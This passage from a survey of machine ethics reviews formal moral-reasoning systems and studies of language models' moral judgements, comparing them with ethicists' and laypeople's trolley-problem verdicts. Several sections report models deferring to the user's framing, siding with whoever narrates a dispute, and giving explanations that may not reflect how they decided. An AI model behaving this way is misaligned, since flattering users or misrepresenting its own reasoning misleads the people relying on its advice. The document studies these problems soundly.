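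Z3 can detect this error because it breaks one of the three conditions. If the novel included a neighbour with bread to spare, but the encoding gave the man no legal way to get food, Z3 couldn't detect the mistake.

The encoding also can't express that one duty outweighs the other, because it treats both as absolute. Z3 can therefore confirm that the duties to feed the child and to obey the law conflict, but not help choose between them. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest using weighted constraints. Someone would then have to supply the weights, as in the Andersons' W.D.

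### Better arguments without better judgement

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues left the choice between the duties to a small language model, Gemma-4 4B. They hoped that rewarding it for good arguments would also improve its moral judgement. They paired each of the 156 dilemmas with five ethical theories, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, which gave 780 tasks. For each task, the model wrote eight answers from the viewpoint of the assigned theory. It then compared every pair of answers, in both orders, and the training rewarded the answers it preferred. Z3 did not check the arguments or the verdicts.

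The table shows some results from tests on other material.

| What the model does | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator of a conflict, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

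The model became more consistent in the first respect but not more reliable in the others. This can happen because swapping two options tests for only one kind of error. A model that always approved of lying would pass every time. The swap also can't detect the more serious inconsistency in the second row. If two friends quarrel and each asks who is in the wrong, the model often supports both.

The training mostly changed how the model wrote. It used "must" and "should" more often and gave fewer explanations with "because". De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the easiest available premise, which is the one the user supplied.

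The exact size of these effects is uncertain. The model scored its own answers for the third row. When a larger model scored the same answers, the rate was 54.3% before training and 58.6% after. The rate rose under both scorers, but the figures differed. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one size of model and ran each version of the training once. A larger model might not get worse at fables, but its consistency would still not show that its verdicts were right.

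Putting four selected examples in the prompt, without training, reduced the first figure further, to 2.1%, and the second to 26.8%, but it also raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%. A robot that relied on such a model might give firm, stable advice about Mr. Smith while accepting whatever his daughter said about him without question.

### Principles written in prose

Developers of commercial language models also use principles, but write them in ordinary language. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a language model drafts answers, criticises them using a list of principles and rewrites them. Training on the rewritten answers makes similar answers more likely. The model then uses the same principles to compare pairs of answers, and these comparisons supply the reward for further training. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in 2024, a language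 model learns the text of a safety policy and reasons about the relevant parts before it answers.

Exceptions are easier to handle because the principle and the case are both in ordinary language. A principle such as "don't deceive people in ways they would object to" can forbid the lie about the junkyard and allow a bluff at cards, without anyone writing a rule about games. However, no solver can check whether the answer follows from the principle, because "in ways they would object to" has no definition that a program could apply. The language model may also apply the phrase differently in two similar cases. GRACE is a compromise because it can surround a language model with explicit rules that people can inspect.

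Delphi, which its developers described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, learned from people's judgements instead. If it judges that lying to Mr. Smith is wrong, there is no written principle to check that verdict against. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues add that short descriptions with a single correct label let models exploit surface cues. For example, a program could score well by rejecting every sentence that contains the word "lie", but it would misjudge the card game.

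A language model trained on written principles can at least cite one as the basis for its answer, but the citation is useful only if that principle influenced the answer.

### Do the stated reasons drive the answer?

HERA takes its reasons from the formula that produced the verdict. A language model generates its reasons as more text, which can sound plausible even if the model reached its decision in another way. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compares the reasons models give before and after they decide. It uses 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the car must hit one of two people or groups. The versions vary the number of people and their age, gender, fitness and social status.

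Another language model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight types count as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and eight count as deontological, such as protecting the vulnerable. The first score below is the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones. The second ranges from 0 (the models always save the smaller group) to 1 (they always save the larger group).

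| | Reasons first, then decision | Decision first, then reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist minus deontological reasons | +0.05 | +0.23 |
| Saving the larger group | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Samway and colleagues conclude that language models' reasoning before a decision favours deontological principles, while their explanations afterwards shift towards consequentialist ones. The averages support the shift, but the reasoning beforehand was split almost evenly between the two.

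Models that reasoned first also saved the larger group more often, so their later explanations may have changed partly because they had different choices to explain. Surprisingly, the models that saved more people appealed less to consequences, perhaps partly because of how the reasons were classified. "All lives are equal" counts as a deontological reason, but models that used it more also tended to save the larger group, presumably because five equal lives count for more than one.

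The reasons models gave before deciding also predicted their choices better than the reasons they gave afterwards did. This suggests that reasoning beforehand is more faithful, although a correlation can't show that the reasons produced the choices.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, are more sceptical. They put six dilemmas to 13 language models and had language models classify the answers by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The judges placed 86% of the answers in the two highest stages, where Kasat and colleagues put only about 20% of people. The type of prompt made no significant difference. They call the pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models to talk like mature moral thinkers without the development that such talk normally reflects.

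High-minded language alone is poor evidence of unfaithful reasoning, since a model could learn good arguments from books without passing through Kohlberg's lower stages. More relevantly, Kasat and colleagues found that some models gave high-stage reasons for low-stage choices. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. In his best-known dilemma, a man can steal a drug for his dying wife, or refuse to steal it, for reasons at any stage. A mismatch between the stage of the reason and the stage assigned to the choice is therefore not clearly a contradiction. Across all the models, reasons and choices were strongly associated.

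### Changing the principle to see what happens

Changing a principle is a better way to find out whether it matters. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) did this in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, using six OpenAI models, including GPT-5, and 100 scenarios. The models reasoned in set steps or answered freely, and they either chose their own ethical theories or had to use one of five. Accuracy in this study means agreement with the answers in existing collections of moral scenarios.

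| | Free choice of theories | One assigned theory |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Free-form answer | 53.8% | 54.0% |

Assigning a theory to models that reasoned in steps lowered their accuracy by more than seven points, so the instruction affected their answers. This doesn't show that reasoning from a single principle is a mistake, because the figures for assigned theories are averages over all five, and theories that contradict one another can't all match the same human-written answer. One of the five treats morality as a bargain between self-interested people, which few of the people who wrote those answers are likely to have had in mind.

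When the models could choose which theory to use, they mixed theories. In a larger test with GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, a scoring model divided 100 points among the five theories at each of four steps in an answer. The leading theory changed between consecutive steps 55–58% of the time, and only 16–18% of answers kept the same leading theory throughout. However, a small shift in points can change which theory leads, since the leading theory typically had about 35 points.

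The scoring is open to doubt. Huang and colleagues had the scoring model rate how well the answers justified their changes of theory, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama's average was 0.19, but nearly 18% of its answers never changed theory and automatically scored 1, so the rest must have averaged only about 0.02. By this measure, Llama hardly ever justified a change, yet human annotators who examined a sample of changes found them logically justified in 94% of their judgements. Samway and colleagues also relied on language models to classify reasons, but they checked some of the classifications by hand and found good agreement. Kasat and colleagues did the same kind of classification with language models as judges, but compared the judges only with one another.

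*Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) tests the newest models in these studies of moral reasoning, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 nano. When four models were given 100 everyday dilemmas and the usual instruction to think step by step, 50–72% of their answers expressed no uncertainty, and 15–31% named at most one person or group with something at stake. A different prompt asked them to name the person deciding and everyone affected, follow the consequences for at least two steps, say what was uncertain, and only then decide. With this prompt, the share of answers expressing no uncertainty fell to 1–24%, and almost none named fewer than two affected parties.

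The second prompt produces a fuller description of the case, including the people the action affects, whom HERA's basic model leaves out. But Cooper and Velásquez measured what the answers mention, not what determined the decision. A model could list Mr. Smith's daughter among the people affected even if removing her from the case wouldn't change its verdict.

HERA's but-for test suggests a way to check whether a model's verdict depends on the reasons it gives. Suppose a model argues that the robot shouldn't lie because Mr. Smith would lose trust in it and his daughter would be upset. A researcher could delete the sentence about the daughter, let the model continue from the remaining text, and repeat this many times to see how often the verdict changes. If it doesn't change, the daughter may have been irrelevant, or the loss of trust may have been enough by itself. The researcher would therefore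 have to delete the reasons in combination as well as one at a time, as Lindner and colleagues do with the steps of a plan.

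## Do the verdicts agree with human moral judgement?

Deleting a reason can show whether a verdict depends on it, but not whether the verdict is right. Researchers usually check that by comparing the system's verdicts with those of ethicists or ordinary people, or by comparing how the system reaches a verdict with how people do. A system can do well on one comparison and badly on another. For example, a system that applies the doctrine of double effect agrees with most people that throwing the switch is permissible and pushing the man off the footbridge is not, but most people can't give a reason that accounts for the difference.

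### Agreement with ethicists

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered a moral version, in which the conversation is about right and wrong. Because the judge could identify a machine that behaved better than people, they also considered a comparative version, in which the judge sees what the person and the machine did and decides which of them acted less morally. The machine passes if the judge doesn't pick it more often than the person.

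Anderson and Anderson credit this paper with inspiring the "ethical Turing test" that they gave GenEth, their program that learns rules from ethicists' cases. In their test, ethicists answer multiple-choice questions about dilemmas, and the researchers count how many answers match the program's. This is simpler than the paper's version because nobody has to guess who is the machine. The test had 28 questions about four kinds of decision: reminding patients to take medication, asking them to reconsider a refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and taking control of a car. The wording of the Andersons' article suggests 28 questions of each kind, but its totals fit only 28 altogether. Five ethicists took the test, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched GenEth's.

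GenEth had learned its rules from 17 of the 28 cases, so the rules are bound to give the agreed answers to those. Those 17 cases show only whether other ethicists accept what the program was taught. Only the other 11 test how well the rules extend to new cases. One of the five ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with GenEth every time. Without that ethicist, 95 of 112 answers (85%) matched GenEth's.

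Anderson and Anderson stress that a majority of the five ethicists agreed with GenEth in each of the 28 dilemmas, and they see this as a consensus. But their totals imply that six of these majorities were only three to two. The 17 disagreements fell in 11 dilemmas, with at most two in each, so six dilemmas must have had two disagreements and the other five must have had one. The project's own ethicist never disagreed with GenEth, so the four outsiders must have split evenly in those six.

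| | All five ethicists | The four outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched GenEth's | 123 of 140 (88%) | 95 of 112 (85%) |
| Dilemmas in which a majority agreed with GenEth | 28 | 22 |
| Dilemmas in which the ethicists were evenly split | 0 | 6 |
| How often two ethicists agreed with each other, on average | 80% | 77% |

(The last row assumes two possible answers to each question.) The ethicists agreed with GenEth more often than with one another. Anyone who always gives the majority's answer will match individuals better than they match one another, so this doesn't mean that the program has better judgement. But GenEth could not have scored higher. Given how the ethicists were divided, no set of answers would have matched more than 123 of their 140 answers, or 95 of the outsiders' 112.

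One of the new questions was about a driver who is mildly speeding. Under the rule that GenEth learned from its six driving cases, the car should take control if mild speeding scores −1 for keeping within the limit, but leave the driver in control if it scores 0. At least three ethicists agreed with GenEth's answer, but Anderson and Anderson don't give that answer or the score they used, so it is impossible to tell whether the agreement supports the rule or a sensible choice of score.

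Anderson and Anderson expect that rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer could improve the result. This might remove some misunderstandings, but it would also tell the ethicists which features GenEth considers, and working out which features matter is a large part of judging a dilemma.

### Agreement with ordinary people

Far more data exist on what laypeople think about trolley cases. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) analysed answers from about 5,000 website visitors from 120 countries, most of them American. They compared only each person's first answer, to keep one case from influencing the next.

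They used the switch and footbridge cases and two versions of the loop case, in which the side track leads back towards the five. In one version, the body of a man on the loop stops the train. In the other, a heavy object behind him would stop it anyway, so his death is only a side effect. The table compares their results with the verdicts from three of HERA's principles, counting the man's death in the footbridge case as a means.

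| Case | People who permitted the action | Utilitarian | Double effect | Do-no-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 89% | permissible | permissible | forbidden |
| Footbridge | 11% | permissible | forbidden | forbidden |
| Loop, man's body stops the train | 56% | permissible | forbidden | forbidden |
| Loop, object behind him would stop it | 72% | permissible | permissible | forbidden |

Which principle best fits human judgement depends on how agreement is measured. If only the majority's verdict in each case counts, the utilitarian principle and double effect tie, with three matches out of four. The utilitarian principle disagrees with the majority on the footbridge case, and double effect disagrees on the first loop case. If every answer counts, double effect matches 73.5% of answers on average, the utilitarian principle 57% and do-no-harm 43%. Double effect is close to the maximum of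 76.5% that any set of yes-or-no verdicts could reach.

The two loop cases are the fairest test of the doctrine of double effect because they differ only in whether the man's death is a means. Approval fell from 72% when his death was a side effect to 56% when it was a means, whereas the doctrine should permit the first action and forbid the second. People seem to treat the use of someone's death as a reason against an action, but one that other reasons can outweigh. This is closer to Ross's prima facie duties than to HERA's condition that nothing bad may be a means to something good.

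The doctrine fits the judgements of a group better than those of individuals. When people saw both loop cases in one session, only 5.8% judged them differently. Hauser and colleagues suspected that the cases looked too similar side by side, so they wrote to people who had seen only one and had judged it as the doctrine requires. They asked these people about the other case, on average 20 weeks after the first. Of the 207 who replied, 33% also judged the second case as the doctrine requires.

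Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite this research as a reason to automate double effect and write that people's choices "adhered to" the doctrine. Their theorem prover agrees with the majority on the two scenarios they simulated, throwing a switch and pushing a man off a bridge. But the push, unlike the switch, requires touching the man and exposes him to a new threat instead of redirecting an existing one. People may be responding to those differences, so a program could give the popular verdicts for a reason that has little to do with theirs.

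### Means, omission or touch?

In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) isolated some of these differences. They had 332 people rate actions and omissions on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The scenarios came in 18 pairs, and the two scenarios in each pair were designed to differ in a single factor.

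In one scenario, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway railway boxcar. The man's body slows the boxcar and saves five people. The second column below shows how much the average rating differed between this scenario and a variant of it. The third shows the range of this difference across all six pairs of scenarios that tested the same factor.

| What changes | Difference from Evan's case | Range across six pairs |
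|---|---|---|
| The agent pushes the man by hand (worse) | 1.07 | 0.10–1.07 |
| The agent lets the man fall instead of dropping him (better) | 0.70 | 0.26–1.69 |
| The man's fall is a side effect of diverting the boxcar (better) | 0.50 | 0.24–1.12 |

All 18 pairs differed in the expected direction, and 17 of the differences were statistically significant. In the boxcar scenarios, touching the man made about twice as much difference as using him as a means. In *The means/side-effect distinction in moral cognition*, Feltz and May (2017) pooled 101 studies with 24,058 participants and found that the effect of the distinction depends mainly on whether the agent causes the harm through personal contact. They call the overall difference small, although their estimate of 0.87 standard deviations would usually count as large.

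None of HERA's principles refers to physical contact. But in the planning models, Lindner and colleagues gave a negative utility to pushing but not to pulling a lever, which looked arbitrary. That negative utility may describe what people object to more accurately than the condition on means does.

The second row of the table gives some support to HERA's convention that an agent who refrains from acting doesn't cause what follows. People judge letting a man fall less harshly than making him fall. But they treat this as a difference of degree, whereas HERA's do-no-harm principle forbids making him fall and always permits letting him fall.

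### Following a rule without being able to state it

Cushman and colleagues also asked people to explain why they had judged two scenarios differently. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it named a real difference between the scenarios that could account for the person's answers. 81% of explanations about actions and omissions were sufficient, as were 60% of those about contact, but only 32% of those about means and side effects. In 22% of the explanations about means and side effects, people said they were unsure how to justify their answers, and in 17% they denied there was any moral difference. Others invented facts that weren't in the story or claimed to have clicked the wrong button.

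Hauser and colleagues found the same for the switch and the footbridge. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the two cases, but 70% of the usable explanations were still insufficient. Among people who had read moral philosophy, 41% gave a sufficient explanation, compared with 27% of the others.

Speakers of a language similarly follow rules of grammar that they can't state. *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* (Hauser, Young and Cushman, 2008) argues that all humans have a moral faculty, which judges actions from their causes and consequences. If this is right, a formal principle could describe human judgement as a linguist's rule describes speech, and people might learn something from HERA's explanation of a verdict about their own judgement that they couldn't have put into words. But people who weren't following a rule would also be unable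 to state it. Evidence that they follow the doctrine has to come from the pattern of their verdicts, and the loop cases show that this pattern doesn't match what the doctrine permits and forbids.

A model of human judgement therefore needs degrees of permissibility. In 2015, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues published one that infers an agent's intentions by comparing the chosen action with its alternatives in a causal diagram, then combines the intentions with the outcomes to predict how permissible people will find the action. They used it to explain people's ratings of familiar and new trolley problems. Unlike HERA's verdicts, a graded model can represent the difference between 56% and 72%. But a robot must either divert a train or not, so its designers would still have to choose a threshold for permissibility.

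Kuhnert and colleagues, who include HERA's developers, used their causal models to predict how hard people find a dilemma. The utilitarian and Pareto principles both require the crew of the overloaded boat to throw the biggest person overboard. They differ on the switch case, where Pareto also permits doing nothing, so Kuhnert and colleagues expected people to find that case harder. They added a case with the same structure, in which doctors can save a pregnant woman's triplets only with a treatment that kills her.

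Sixty people recruited online saw two cases at a time and chose the one that was harder to decide. They split 30–30 between the pregnancy and the switch, chose the pregnancy over the boat by 38 to 22, and chose the switch over the boat by 44 to 16. All three results fit the prediction. However, the boat was the only case of its kind in the experiment, and the instructions told people to aim at saving lives. People could also find the boat easier simply because the biggest person will drown whatever the crew do, without comparing any principles. *Causal Structure of Moral Dilemmas Predicts Perceived Difficulty of Making a Decision* (Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, 2018) describes the same design with 60 participants, apparently the same people, so it is not a replication.

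Other experiments suggest that people notice conflicts between moral considerations with little deliberation. In the three studies reported in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, people were less confident and had more difficulty when utilitarian and duty-based considerations pointed in different directions. Giving them a demanding second task at the same time didn't reduce this sensitivity. Noticing a conflict is still much less than what HERA does, which is to test each principle separately and in full.

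People also differ from HERA in how they judge causes. HERA establishes what caused what before it applies a principle, whereas *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008) reports evidence that people's moral judgements can affect what they regard as a cause. A modeller who already thinks that the crew wronged the man they threw overboard may therefore be more likely to write a situation model whose variables make the throw a cause of his death. The modeller's moral judgement would then be built into the model before HERA applied any principle.

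### Should a robot judge as people judge each other?

The trolley surveys asked about human agents. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assume that people will expect autonomous systems to deal with moral dilemmas in human-like ways, and they count this in favour of double effect. But they also cite a 2015 experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues, in which participants expected a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and blamed the robot more than a human if it didn't.

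In the switch case, this favours a principle that requires the robot to act, as the utilitarian principle does, over one that merely permits it. It doesn't imply that people want robots to push men off bridges. The finding also means that designers can't simply use the percentages for human bystanders as the standard for a machine. If they want a care robot to behave as patients expect, they have to ask patients about care robots.

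### What does agreement prove?

Even perfect agreement would show only that a system's verdicts match what people believe. David Hume pointed out that a conclusion about what ought to be doesn't follow from premises that only state what is, so "most people think this is permissible" doesn't imply "this is permissible".

Takemoto's *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why the objection matters in practice. It compared 75 model configurations with the results of the Moral Machine, an online survey that collected 40 million decisions about what a driverless car should do when it can't avoid a collision. Takemoto calculated how strongly each of nine factors, such as age, number of people and legality, influenced the models' choices, then measured how far these nine numbers were from the human averages. A tenfold increase in a model's size reduced the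 distance by about 21%, and models that reasoned at length were closer to people than those that didn't.

Takemoto concedes that such dilemmas have no objectively correct answers, but still describes the smaller distance as better alignment and more reliable moral judgement. One of the nine factors is social status. If people prefer to save those of higher status, a model that shares this preference is closer to them by this measure than one that gives status no weight, though few designers would want a model to share it.

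Human judgements also shift for reasons that few people would defend. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 109 articles with 49,564 participants, found that describing the same outcomes as lives saved or as lives lost had a moderate effect on moral judgements (d = 0.50, or half a standard deviation, when different people saw each version). Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) discuss experiments in which judging one dilemma changed people's judgement of the next, often in only one of the two orders. A consistent system can't agree with people both before and after such a shift.

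Defenders of the comparison can answer with reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgements to fit each other. On this view, a judgement is evidence about morality that people may reject after reflection, and a principle gains support from the judgements they keep.

For example, many people in the study by Cushman and colleagues realised that physical contact had influenced their judgements, but they were relatively unwilling to endorse it as morally valid. A designer could therefore leave contact out of a principle, even though the system would then match people's first answers less often. The distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect is harder to deal with. On average, people rated harm as a means as worse, but some who had done so denied that the distinction mattered when they saw the two cases side by side. Reflective equilibrium doesn't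 specify whether their first reaction or their later denial should count.

This reply justifies testing a system against human judgement, since anyone who defends a moral principle has to start from some judgements, but not giving every survey answer equal weight. Quick answers on a website are weak evidence. Ethicists' considered answers are probably better, although Hooker and Kim doubt that professional training makes intuitions more reliable. People may still reach an equilibrium in which their principles fit their prejudices.

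Agreement is more direct evidence of success if the aim is to build a machine that people accept. But people can accept a machine because it writes well. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a column in the *New York Times*. These ratings measure how the advice strikes readers. Lyu and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to doubt that they also measure whether the advice is right, since one version of GPT-4o moved people towards duty-based judgements and another towards utilitarian ones.

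Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued against the moral Turing test in 2016. In their view, a test based on imitation is open to deception, lets inadequate reasoning pass, and may hold a machine to a lower standard than it could reach. They would replace it with verification, which requires designers to build transparent reasoning that others can check before the machine acts. Systems with explicit principles suit this proposal well. But verification can't entirely replace comparison with human moral judgement. Even if a proof shows that an unmanned aircraft always follows its ranking of ethical concerns, people still have to judge whether the ranking is good.

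### What a stronger test would contain

A stronger test would use cases written by people outside the project and never seen by the system's designers. Many would come in pairs, some differing in a feature that the principle treats as relevant, such as whether a harm is a means to an end, and others only in wording or a person's name. A good system should distinguish between the cases in the first kind of pair and treat those in the second kind alike. Pairs also prevent a crude rule from scoring well by luck. For example, a car that always took control would match the agreed answer in four of GenEth's six driving cases.

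Several people would then turn each story into a situation model, without knowing what verdict the designers hoped for. Suppose five of them encode the robot's lie to Mr. Smith. Three write that he exercises because of his false belief, and double effect forbids the lie in their models. The other two write that he exercises because of the lie, and double effect permits it. Whether the system agreed with ethicists would then depend on whose model the researchers used. They should report how often the models lead to the same verdict before they compare any verdict with a human one.

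The human judges would have no connection to the project. They would know that the agent is a robot, have time to reconsider, and be allowed to answer that they were undecided. Researchers would report the system's score alongside the highest score possible given the judges' disagreements and the scores of simple alternatives. On Hauser and colleagues' four cases, for instance, double effect scores 16.5 percentage points above the utilitarian principle and 3 points below the maximum.

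Finally, the judges would score reasons separately from verdicts, after writing down their own. A judge might permit the crew to throw the biggest person off the boat because this saves three others. HERA's do-no-harm principle permits it too, but only because he would have drowned anyway. A test that compared only verdicts would count this as agreement, but a judge who read HERA's reason could object that it would also excuse shooting a man already dying of poison.
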